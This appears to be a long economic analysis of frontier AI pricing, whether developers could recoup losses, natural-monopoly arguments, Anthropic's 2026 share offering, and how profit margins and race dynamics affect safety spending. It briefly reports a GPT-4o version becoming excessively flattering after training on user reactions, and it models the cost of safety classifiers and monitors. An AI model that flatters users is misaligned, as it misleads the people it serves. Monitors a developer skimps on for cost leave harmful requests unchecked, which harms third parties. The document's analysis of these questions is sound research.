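Shares of spending understate the use of cheap models. If open-weight models handled half of all tokens at a tenth of the average price of the rest, they would receive 9% of spending. Price cuts also distort comparisons over time, because a seller that halves its price loses share of spending even if its customers use its models as much as before.

Big Technology expects six or more frontier developers instead of two or three, which would reduce margins. That forecast depends on Meta, SpaceX, Moonshot AI and others continuing to fund new models while prices fall. In an interview cited by Brookings, Amodei said he expects the cost of developing models to keep the number of sellers small.

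## Whether AI companies could recover their losses

Whether a company can recover its losses depends on how much it lost, how long it can earn higher profits afterwards and how likely the plan is to work. It comes out ahead only if

chance of success × present value of the extra later profit > loss

To an investor who wants a return of 15% a year, $1.15 next year has a present value of $1.

### What OpenAI would have to earn

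OpenAI made an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025. If its investors wanted a return of 15% a year, OpenAI would need about $8.3 billion in extra profit each year from 2028 to 2032 to recover that loss. A profit of $1 in each of those five years would have been worth $2.53 in 2025, and $20.92 billion ÷ 2.53 is about $8.3 billion. If the plan had only an even chance of working, the required profit would double to about $16.5 billion a year.

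For comparison, OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $25 billion a year in March 2026, according to a news report cited in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026). Recovering losses made after 2025 would require additional profits.

Most of OpenAI's 2025 loss came from research spending rather than low prices. Research cost $19.18 billion in the accounts that Zitron obtained, and without it the operating loss would have been $1.74 billion. OpenAI can recover that spending by selling better products, as any inventive company does, without any rival leaving the market.

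OpenAI does not publish how much of its loss came from subsidising prices, which it does through free use and heavily used subscriptions. The table uses an assumed figure of $3 billion, which is 40% of what OpenAI spent on serving all its users in 2025. It also shows what happens if competition ends the higher profits after two years.

| Extra profit needed each year from 2028 | To recover the whole loss of $20.92 billion | To recover an assumed subsidy of $3 billion |
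|---|---|---|
| Five years, certain to succeed | $8.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Five years, even odds | $16.5 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Two years, certain to succeed | $17.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Two years, even odds | $34.0 billion | $4.9 billion |

ChatGPT had about 50 million paying subscribers in early 2026. An extra $2 a month from each would bring in $1.2 billion a year, enough to recover the assumed subsidy in the most favourable case. Recovering the whole loss this way would take an extra $14 or so a month, and most subscribers now pay $20. Both figures assume that no one cancels. If one in eleven subscribers left after a $2 rise, revenue would be no higher than before, though OpenAI would save the cost of serving them.

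Anthropic has much less to recover. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that serving customers' tokens cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.28 billion. These figures, which are Anthropic's own, give a gross margin of 85%, the same as SemiAnalysis's estimate. Anthropic's larger risk is that future revenue will not cover the compute it has already agreed to buy.

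### What could protect higher prices

Training costs keep out companies that cannot raise hundreds of millions of dollars, but they protect a leader only briefly. Goldstein and Salib note that GPT-4, the best model of 2023, cost more than $100 million to train, while DeepSeek's V3, a better model from late 2024, cost just over $5 million. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a $1 billion model would cost about $600 million after six months and $125 million after two years.

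A saving of 40% in six months does not by itself support Goldstein and Salib's claim that a rival can cheaply match the best model six months late. They add that performance rises slowly with compute. If doubling a model's performance takes 1,000 times the compute, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach about 79% of the leader's performance. Whether that is good enough depends on the task. The $5 million figure also excludes research before the final training run, though Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI's figure does too.

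Access to compute is a more durable barrier. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi describe a 2024 market in which Nvidia supplied an estimated 80% of specialised AI chips and developers waited months for cloud servers. They worry that cloud companies with their own models can raise costs for rival developers that depend on their cloud services.

The largest developers no longer depend on a single supplier of compute. Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in early 2025, and OpenAI then signed an $11.9 billion contract with CoreWeave (Barnett, 2026, *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*). Anthropic buys from at least six companies. A newcomer without such contracts would have to pay the high short-notice prices that hurt Anthropic's results in the third quarter of 2026. But Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX have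 their own data centres, so scarce compute protects a group of large companies rather than any one of them.

Businesses that have built a model into their own systems have the highest switching costs, yet many have switched. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from Ramp, a corporate card company, showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when customers disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's revenue still grew by nearly half that quarter, and a seasonal dip may explain some of the slowdown, so this is only moderate evidence that customers leave quickly when quality slips.

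Consumers face fewer obstacles to switching but have switched less. Barnett cites StatCounter figures showing that ChatGPT had 75% of the American chatbot market in December 2025, compared with 9.4% for Microsoft's Copilot, 7.4% for Perplexity and almost 6% for Gemini. Most of those users pay nothing, so their loyalty does not show that OpenAI could charge them more.

Accumulated memory could make users harder for competitors to win over. Stucke and Ezrachi expect a model that has learned a person's writing style and preferences to be difficult to replace. They give the example of ChatGPT's custom instructions, which let users state their preferences once for all later conversations. Those instructions are a weak barrier because a user can copy them into another chatbot in a minute. Information gathered over a year of conversations is harder to move, particularly if the user has never seen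 it written down.

The strongest protection against imitation would be AI that speeds up its owner's research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan built around AI that improves AI, and notes Anthropic's warning that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. Suppose a follower is six months behind a leader and both are moving at the same speed. If the leader's own models then doubled its rate of progress, after a year it would be 18 months ahead, measured at the follower's pace. Imitation, which Goldstein and Salib describe as easy, would become much harder.

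That advantage would last only if followers lacked equally useful research tools. If the leader sells its best model, rivals' engineers can use it too, unless the leader refuses to serve them. The leader could prevent this by keeping the model to itself, but it would then give up sales. Several developers are pursuing the same goal, so an investor in any one of them cannot assume that it will be the one to gain a lasting advantage.

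### What could undo them

Open-weight models limit what a developer can charge for any task those models can do. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a leader can charge monopoly prices only for work that no open model can yet handle. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, which is consistent with this conclusion. A developer in that position has to re-establish its high margins with each new model.

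Both sides of the argument about open models use Android as evidence. Barnett emphasises how quickly Google's free phone software displaced Nokia's, whose market share fell from 37% in early 2009 to 4% in early 2014. Stucke and Ezrachi emphasise what they call a Venus flytrap: once Android ran on about three-quarters of the world's mobile devices, Google required phone makers to install its search engine and other apps, and took 15% to 30% of app developers' sales.

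An AI developer that has released open models can only partly cut off the businesses that depend on them. It can keep its next model private, as Meta did with Muse Wonder in October 2026, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Old models lose value within months, though, so a business that built on open models would still suffer if every capable developer stopped releasing them.

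Routing also makes it harder for a developer to profit from high prices. Services such as OpenRouter let a customer send each task to a different supplier. Suppose a business spends $100,000 a month on a frontier model and finds that a model at a tenth of the price can handle tasks that account for 70% of the bill. It would then pay $30,000 for the difficult work and $7,000 for the rest. If the frontier developer raised its prices by 20%, it would collect an extra $6,000 a month instead of $20,000, and the customer would have a reason to move more work.

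Large bills give customers a motive to switch to cheaper models. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. Matt Rogers, who runs the household technology company Mill, called the risk of such switching "existential and, frankly, escalating." Neither remark shows how many customers switch. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) treats reliance on one supplier as a risk for businesses to manage.

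Anthropic's contracts also generally let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn. In June 2026 customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic's revenue for that quarter. Anthropic has been offering lower token prices to businesses that accept multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. These contracts make revenue more secure, but recovering losses requires higher prices, and the discounts keep prices lower at least until the contracts end.

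Anthropic's own obligations are much firmer. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, puts its commitments for compute and infrastructure at $900 billion, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in a little over $67 billion in a year, slightly less than the $70 billion. Its revenue must therefore grow to cover these commitments, and if growth stalled, the company would be more likely to cut prices to fill its data centres than to raise prices.

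A price war is also unlikely to exhaust any of the main rivals soon. OpenAI had a $110 billion funding round in February 2026, SpaceX raised about $75 billion in June, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November, and Axios reported that Google was planning to raise $80 billion. OpenAI looks the most exposed, since its cash at the end of 2025 would have covered little more than another year of similar losses, but the new funding gave it several more years at that rate. The *Brooke Group* test first requires that low prices would have their intended effect on the rival, which would be hard to show for any of these four. It would be easier to show for a small start-up, but driving one out would do little to raise prices while the large companies remained.

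### The natural monopoly debate

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two or more. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI may be one, because training is expensive and answering a question is cheap. If they are right, a company that takes losses now could gain a market position that no rival would find worth challenging.

With a fixed cost *F* and a cost *c* for each of *Q* units, one company spends *F* + *cQ* to serve the market. Two companies that each pay the fixed cost together spend 2*F* + *cQ*. One company is always cheaper in this simple model, but the saving is significant only if *F* is large relative to *cQ*.

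Goldstein and Salib consider the added cost of a second company small. They compare GPT-5's training cost of about $1 billion with roughly $5 billion for running ChatGPT and more than $10 billion in revenue. On those figures, a second company would raise the total cost of serving the market from $6 billion to $7 billion, or 17%. But frontier developers also pay for experiments and for the next model. If the fixed cost is OpenAI's whole research budget for 2025 and the remaining cost is its cost of revenue, a second company would raise the total by 72%, from $26.7 billion to $45.9 billion.

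The larger figure is a more accurate measure of the cost of staying at the frontier, and it weakens this part of Goldstein and Salib's case. They reply, with good reason, that rival research programmes don't merely duplicate each other's work. Nobody knows which approach will work, so several companies trying different ones may find improvements that a single company would miss. They also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, even though Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017 and had more money and computing power than any start-up.

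Stucke and Ezrachi describe a different route to dominance, in which a developer gets more data as more software companies build on its model, uses that data to improve the model, and so attracts still more companies. Goldstein and Salib respond that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult problems and training strengthens the methods that worked. Well-designed problems are then the scarce input, and user data matters little. Too much training on users' reactions can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering.

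Stucke and Ezrachi say the feedback loop also operates in metered access, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on those customers' data by default. Business spending also shifted from OpenAI to Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a self-reinforcing lead.

The evidence better supports Stucke and Ezrachi's argument about companies that build applications. They predicted that developers would forbid customers from building competing products, enter their customers' markets and cut off those that became a threat. Anthropic has since done all three, most visibly when it cut off Windsurf. A developer could therefore gain power over the businesses that depend on it without dominating the market for models.

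Barnett doubts that even this calls for intervention. He argues that technology markets often change leaders suddenly, that partnerships between cloud companies and developers are mostly non-exclusive, and that specialised models leave room for many sellers. His evidence on partnerships is strong, since OpenAI used its freedom to change suppliers. His confidence that no single seller will come to dominate the market is more convincing for business customers than for consumers, given ChatGPT's 75% share in his own figures.

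Frontier AI in 2026 therefore looks like a market with room for several very large companies and few small ones. Goldstein and Salib would welcome that outcome. In their view, a short period of unusually high profit rewards the company that advances the frontier, and imitators then bring prices down. A developer could recover its research costs in such a market, but it would struggle to keep prices high for the five years assumed above.

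### Advertising, tied products and shared restraint

OpenAI could recover its losses from advertisers without charging users more. In early 2026, ChatGPT had about 850 million users who did not pay. Advertising would have to bring in nearly $10 a year from each of them, after the cost of serving them, to produce $8.3 billion a year. For the $3 billion subsidy, about $1.40 would be enough. ChatGPT's share of the consumer market is more valuable for advertising than for raising subscription prices, because free users have little reason to leave as long as the advertisements are tolerable.

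Google and Microsoft can recover the cost of cheap AI through products they already sell. Stucke and Ezrachi fear that the two companies will favour their own models in their search engines, office software and app stores. Barnett replies that a better bundle benefits customers, and that bundling should be illegal only when it shuts out equally efficient rivals. He adds that OpenAI began selling bundles of ChatGPT and related services in 2025, some of them cheaper than Microsoft's. Independent developers can therefore offer bundles too, but they lack profits like those from Windows or Google Search to fund a long period of low prices.

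A few sellers might also keep prices high without any agreement, if each expects the others to respond to a price cut by cutting theirs. If three developers each earned $10 billion a year at high prices, one could undercut the others and earn $24 billion for a year, then $4 billion a year once they responded. If the lower profits lasted forever, they would cost it $40 billion in present value at a 15% discount rate, more than the $14 billion it gained. But if new models reset the market after one year of lower profits, the loss would be only about $5 billion, and undercutting would be profitable.

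Frontier models rarely lead for a year, so any restraint on pricing could easily break down. Private discounts on large contracts also make price cuts harder for rivals to see. When developers matched each other's prices in 2026, they mostly did so by cutting them. Google's plan to raise the price of Gemini 4 Argon to that of Claude Opus 5.5 in December is a possible exception, although the increase could also be the end of an introductory offer.

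### Anthropic's share offering

Investors can recover their money by selling shares long before a company recovers its losses. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after selling shares at $83 each. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that this price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 and fell to about $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any initial public offering.

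The offering gave early investors little of the quick exit that venture predation depends on. According to Ortutay, Anthropic itself sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares, so existing shareholders received only about $2 billion. However, their remaining shares had risen greatly in value, and a public market makes them easier to sell later. OpenAI does not plan to list until 2027. Stan wrote in June that it was aiming for a valuation of $1 trillion in its offering.

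People who bought at $83 would need Anthropic to do much more than recover its past losses. If its profits never grew, it would have to earn about $150 billion a year, more than twice its revenue at the third-quarter rate, to give them a 10% return. If profits grew by 5% a year indefinitely, it could start by earning $75 billion a year.

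## How profit margins affect spending on safety

A company's profit margin can affect its safety spending through four channels: the cash it has available, the cost of safeguards that run on every request, the future profits an accident would destroy, and the rewards or penalties it expects from customers and courts. A thin margin usually weakens the case for spending on safety, but it makes it cheaper to delay a release. All four channels affect a developer even if its rivals don't react.

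### Cash for safety work

A shortage of cash can stop worthwhile safety work when investors don't know which tests are worth the money. If they knew that a $10 million test would prevent $20 million of expected losses, they would have reason to pay for it even at a company that loses money. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016), a study of American workplace injuries, points out that safety spending pays off slowly and that its benefits are hard to measure because serious accidents are rare. A manager who is short of money may therefore cut it first. The paper gives the example of a 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery. Federal investigators blamed the explosion partly on a decision not to replace a worn valve.

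Whether low margins reduce safety spending depends on how much money a company can draw on, not on whether it makes a profit. Anthropic held about $131 billion in mid-2026, so its small operating loss in the next quarter would not have stopped it from paying for evaluations.

A company with plenty of cash can still be short of compute. If all its chips are busy, it gives up more than $60 million in revenue by running a safety experiment on a megawatt of data-centre capacity for a year, based on SemiAnalysis's estimate for Anthropic. The higher its margins, the more profit it gives up.

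Delaying a product also costs a developer more when its profit margin is higher. Suppose a new product would sell 100 trillion tokens a month at $4.00 per million. Postponing it by a month costs $200 million in profit if serving the tokens costs $2.00 per million, but only $40 million if serving them costs $3.60.

### Safeguards on every request

Suppose a monitor that checks requests and answers for dangerous content adds 10% to the cost of serving customers. At a price of $4.00 per million tokens and a serving cost of $2.00, the monitor costs 20 cents, or 10% of the $2.00 margin. At a serving cost of $3.60, it costs 36 cents, or 90% of the 40-cent margin. In general, with a price *p*, a serving cost *c* and a monitor that adds a fraction *m* to that cost:

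share of the margin = *mc* ÷ (*p* − *c*)

Anthropic has published compute figures for classifiers that block attempts to get help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2025, added 23.7% to inference compute. A January 2026 version added about 1%. The newer version runs a check that uses little compute on every exchange and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. For example, if the first check adds 0.5% to the compute for every request and the second adds 25% for 2% of requests, the total increase is 1%.

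The table shows how much of the margin each monitor would take at a price of $4.00. A serving cost of $0.60 corresponds to Anthropic's inference margin of 85% in the first half of 2026.

| Serving cost per million tokens | Margin before monitoring | Monitor adds 1% | Adds 10% | Adds 23.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | $3.40 | 0.2% of the margin | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| $2.00 | $2.00 | 1% | 10% | 23.7% |
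| $3.60 | $0.40 | 9% | 90% | 213%, a loss |

Even a developer with a thin margin has little financial reason to leave out this kind of filter when its overhead is 1%. But the classifiers are designed to detect a narrow set of dangers. Having a second capable model review everything an agent does during a long task could cost far more.

A heavily used subscription may have no margin left to pay for monitoring. If a subscriber on a $200 plan already costs Anthropic about $2,000 a month, a monitor that adds 10% to that cost would increase the monthly loss by $200, as much as the entire fee. Anthropic could offset this by cutting the usage limit by about 9%.

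A company that wants the highest long-term profit compares the monitor's cost of 36 cents with the losses it prevents, so the monitor may be worthwhile even if it takes nearly all of today's margin. Thin margins matter more when managers have to meet a short-term target, or when monitoring would make a profitable product lose money.

How much a monitor reduces a developer's margin also depends on whether the developer can raise its price. If a law requires every developer to run the same monitor, they may all be able to raise prices by roughly the extra cost and keep about the same margins. A developer that is the only one to run the monitor has to accept a lower margin unless its customers will pay more for the added safety.

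### Future profits worth protecting

A serious accident could drive away customers or lead a government to shut down a product, so a company also spends on safety to protect what it expects to earn later. It gains by spending more until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss:

(fall in the chance of an accident from one more dollar) × *δV* = 1

Here *V* is the future profit an accident would destroy, discounted by *δ* as before.

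Suppose the annual chance of a ruinous accident equals $1 million divided by annual safety spending. Spending $50 million leaves a 2% chance, and spending $100 million leaves 1%. If the accident would destroy future profits worth $10 billion today, the company should spend $100 million, because another $1 million would lower the risk by about 0.01 percentage points, which is worth about $1 million. If only $2.5 billion is at stake, the best amount is $50 million. A company that loses three-quarters of its future profits would therefore halve its safety spending, which doubles the risk.

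In this condition, this year's profit matters only as a small part of the company's total prospects. The next table compares three companies that face the same accident risk and discount future profits at 15% a year.

| Expected profits | Value today | Safety spending per year | Annual chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses $1 billion a year for two years, then earns $3 billion a year for eight | $8.6 billion | $92 million | 1.1% |
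| Earns $200 million a year indefinitely | $1.3 billion | $37 million | 2.7% |
| Loses $1 billion a year for two years, then earns $500 million a year for eight | $0.07 billion | $8 million | 12% |

The first company sells at a loss today but spends two and a half times as much on safety as the second, which is already profitable. The third has the same early losses as the first, but lasting price competition has removed most of its later profit, so it has almost no reason left to avoid an accident.

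By this reasoning, a developer would be more careful if it could later raise prices to recoup its losses, which American competition law treats as a danger to customers. But larger future profits also increase the reward for finishing first, and in strategic models of racing this incentive works against caution.

The incentive to spend on safety also depends on how long investors plan to hold their shares. Those who plan to sell soon care about later profits only if they affect the current share price, which may not reflect risks that share buyers cannot see.

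### Customers, courts and outsiders

Customers can reward a safer company by paying more or staying longer. Rose (1990) notes in *Profitability and Product Quality*, a study of airline accidents, that a safer airline may be able to charge higher fares, pay lower wages and get cheaper insurance. But customers can reward safety only if they can observe it. Savage, a transport economist at Northwestern University, argues that airlines should in theory offer different levels of safety, but that market failures leave the mainstream ones with little reason to differ. A business buying access to an AI model has a similar problem, because it can test how often the model makes mistakes much more easily than it can judge whether the developer protects the model from theft.

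The threat of losing customers is also weaker when each customer brings in little profit. A developer whose customers leave loses $2.00 of profit per million tokens in the first monitoring example, but only 40 cents in the second. If a heavy subscriber costs more to serve than the monthly fee, the developer's profit rises when that person leaves.

Courts usually base damages on the harm done, not on the company's profit margin, but a company can't pay more than it has. A start-up with $100 million would go bankrupt after a $50 billion judgment, leaving most of the victims' losses uncompensated, while a company with Anthropic's cash could pay in full. The threat of damages therefore gives a company with a large cash balance a stronger incentive to prevent harm, even if it is losing money.

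Some harms fall on people who have no contract with the developer and may never win damages, such as the victims of an attack that someone planned using a model. Suppose an accident would destroy $10 billion of the developer's future profit and do $90 billion of uncompensated harm to others. With the accident risk assumed earlier, the developer spends $100 million a year on safety, but the best amount for society is about $316 million. Doubling the developer's future profit would raise its spending only to about $141 million. Higher margins narrow the gap, but they give the developer no reason to count the $90 billion of harm to others.

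### Airline profits and accidents

Rose followed 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin. She used the earlier margin to reduce the chance that accidents had caused the low profits. She also controlled for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes that affected every airline, such as better technology.

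An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The main estimate was only marginally significant, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. The result is therefore unlikely to arise only because some airlines have better managers, who keep them both safe and profitable.

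The effect was strongest among small airlines. Each extra percentage point of margin went with 2.0% to 2.8% fewer accidents there, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. In records of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986, a one-point increase in margin went with 4% to 8% fewer incidents at small airlines, but large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that safety inspectors may leave them less freedom to cut back on safety.

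In 1986, Golbe found little connection between profits and accidents. Rose attributes such null results to small samples, because accidents are too rare for a few years of data to reveal a modest effect. The two findings may also be compatible, since Golbe studied the established national carriers and Rose also found no clear effect among large airlines.

In a separate review, Rose presents accident data that show no increase in risk after the United States freed airlines to compete on price in 1978, despite fears that their good safety record had depended on economic regulation. If low margins generally caused accidents, the risk might have risen. However, federal safety rules remained in force, so airlines could not cut safety as freely as they cut fares.

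BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports a more complicated pattern in later research on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. The likelihood of an accident was 7% lower for every 10% difference between an airline's results and its profit goal. This may be because managers close to a target cut safety spending to reach it, while those far from it have less to gain. Peter Madsen, who conducted the study, doubts that they do so consciously.

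Caskey and Ozel reported a similar pattern at other companies in 2017, with workplace injuries more common at those that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts than at those that missed or comfortably beat them.

Financial distress also affects quality that passengers can observe. A 2013 study by Phillips and Sertsios, cited by Cohn and Wardlaw, found that airlines in distress mishandled more baggage and had fewer on-time arrivals, and that quality improved once an airline entered bankruptcy. Protection from creditors may have given managers a reason to invest in repeat business again, which would fit the future-profit explanation. However, these findings concern service quality rather than safety, and passengers notice late flights much sooner than a developer's customers would notice weaker testing.

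### Debt, injuries and recalls

Cohn and Wardlaw matched official injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 listed American companies. They compared each workplace with itself over time and adjusted for changes in its industry and state. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by about 22 percentage points, its injury rate the following year tended to rise by 5.6% of the average rate. Companies with more cash or higher cash flow had fewer injuries in a simple comparison, but neither relationship remained in the comparisons of the same workplace over time.

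To test whether money itself affected workplace safety, the researchers used three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. The table's injury figures show the estimated effect of a typical large change in cash flow.

| Event | Companies affected | Estimated effect on injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits | Those with foreign profits to bring home | 8.7% fewer after a gain in cash | Weaker when compared within industries |
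| The credit crisis of 2007–08 | Those with a lot of debt falling due | 11.9% more after a loss of cash | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
| Oil price changes, 2002–09 | Oil companies' workplaces outside the oil business | 8.4% fewer after a gain in cash | Only 150 affected workplaces, at 19 companies |

Each test has a weakness, but the tests involve mostly different companies, so a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain all three results. The effects of the tax holiday and oil prices were stronger at companies with more debt. When Cohn and Wardlaw compared workplaces within the same industry, their ordinary regressions showed no clear effect of either event at companies without debt. This matters for AI because it suggests that extra money improves safety mainly at companies that already have trouble raising it.

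An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer workplace safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small and that it did not compare each company with itself over time. Inspectors' violation counts may also miss safety cuts that increase injuries without breaking a specific rule. However, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw later found that injury rates fell after private equity firms bought companies, even though such purchases usually add debt. They argue that private ownership relieved managers of short-term pressure.

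In *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found that companies with more debt or a greater risk of financial distress had more frequent and more severe product recalls. To test whether financial trouble caused the recalls, they used two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries. They also found more recalls among companies with a lot of debt due when the financial crisis began. Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety, because a careful company may recall a faulty product that a careless one would leave on the market.

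Lenders can also influence safety directly. Loans often include covenants, which are conditions such as a limit on the borrower's total debt. If the company breaks one, its lenders gain power over it. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety deteriorated after lenders gained this power, and attributes the decline to pressure to cut costs. An AI developer could face similar pressure if its funding depended on meeting financial targets.

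### Bank competition and risk

Research on banks tests the effect of expected future profits more directly, by examining what happens when competition lowers them. A bank that makes risky loans keeps the extra profit if the loans are repaid. If enough of them fail to close the bank, depositors or the government insurer bear a large part of the loss, much as outsiders would after an AI accident.

Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (2000), model a bank that can choose safe loans or a gamble in each period. If the gamble fails, regulators close the bank, and it loses its franchise value, meaning the present value of its future profits. The bank chooses safe loans as long as

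extra profit from gambling once ≤ (chance that the gamble fails) × *δ* × franchise value

Suppose a bank earns $10 million a year from safe loans. Gambling would add $4 million to its expected profit but has a 20% chance of failing, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. The bank's franchise value is 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = $100 million. The expected loss of franchise value from gambling is 0.2 × 0.9 × 100 = $18 million, which exceeds the $4 million gain, so the bank stays with safe loans. If competition reduces the profit on safe loans to $2 million a year, the franchise value falls to $20 million. The expected loss from gambling falls to $3.6 million, which is less than the $4 million gain, so the bank gambles.

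Regulators can discourage banks from gambling by making owners put more of their own capital at risk. But Hellmann and colleagues point out that capital is expensive, so the requirement also reduces a bank's future profits and leaves it with less to protect. They propose adding a ceiling on the interest that banks pay depositors, which limits price competition.

A minimum price for model access would be the nearest AI equivalent to a cap on deposit interest rates, but developers could still compete in other ways. When American banks faced such caps, they attracted deposits with gifts such as toasters, and AI developers could similarly offer larger usage allowances. Customers would also pay more, and developers would still have no reason to consider harm to third parties.

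Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether competition had this effect, using data on 85 large American bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, report that he found banks took more risk as their franchise values declined. In their own study of 1986 to 2003, they found that franchise value restrained risk strongly in the early years but less so later, even though average franchise values had risen substantially. By then banks held more capital, and regulators and lenders were paying closer attention to risk, which may have made expected profits less important.

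No regulator monitors AI developers as closely as American supervisors monitor banks, so expected profits may matter more in AI. But banks can often take extra risk by changing which loans they make, and they know roughly how likely those loans are to fail. AI developers have much less experience to help them estimate how much a particular safety measure reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

### Companies with losses and plenty of cash

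At the $1.5 trillion valuation in Anthropic's share offering, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of an accident that would wipe out the company would be worth $1.5 billion to shareholders, more than twice the operating loss in the third quarter. Anthropic can therefore have a strong incentive to avoid such an accident even while earning almost no operating profit. The incentive is much weaker for smaller accidents that would barely affect the share price, and managers may not know which spending would reduce the risk.

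Studies of indebted companies would become more relevant if Anthropic's growth stalled, because its compute commitments would then have first claim on its cash, like debt. Google's right to tie funding to revenue targets could also pressure Anthropic, much as a loan covenant would. If lasting price competition reduced expected profits, Anthropic would have both less money for safety and less to lose from an accident.

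Pressure to meet forecasts could arise sooner, because Anthropic is now a listed company with results close to break-even. In the third quarter of 2026, cutting operating costs by about 3% would have turned its reported loss into a profit. Evaluations and safety research would be tempting places to make some of those cuts, because the savings would raise profit immediately, while any resulting accident might come years later.

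## How cheap access affects the race between developers

A developer deciding how careful to be also has to consider what its rivals will do. Economists and AI researchers have modelled this as a race in which precautions take time. Most of their models leave out the prices customers pay, so cheap access can affect the results only by changing something they include, such as the number of developers, the cost of compute or the value of winning.

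### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster.

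Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is high, skill matters more than risk-taking, because dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds risk in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

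*s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

With five teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. The table lists results calculated from the model's formulas for other cases, all with *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *µ* = 1 | 5 teams, *µ* = 1 | 2 teams, *µ* = 2 | 5 teams, *µ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
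| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, but it becomes less likely the more skill matters. Knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger because teams can tell when they need to take risks. If every team's capability is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead over the second team allows. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams lowers the risk because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

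In this model, low prices would make the race safer if they drove out a serious contender, and more dangerous if they convinced developers that one company would take the whole market, because that would raise *e*. The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single winner and a single choice of safety level, whereas frontier developers share a market and release new models every few months.

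### Cheaper compute and the safety tax

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, come closer to the question of price, because the developers in their model buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning. It may also make the system harder to keep safe, which creates a "safety tax", the extra cost of a safe system compared with an equally capable unsafe one. In their model,

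performance = *B* × (performance compute)^*β*

safety = *A* × (safety compute)^*α* ÷ performance^*θ*

The exponents *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and *θ* measures the size of the safety tax. Safety means the odds against a developer causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one.

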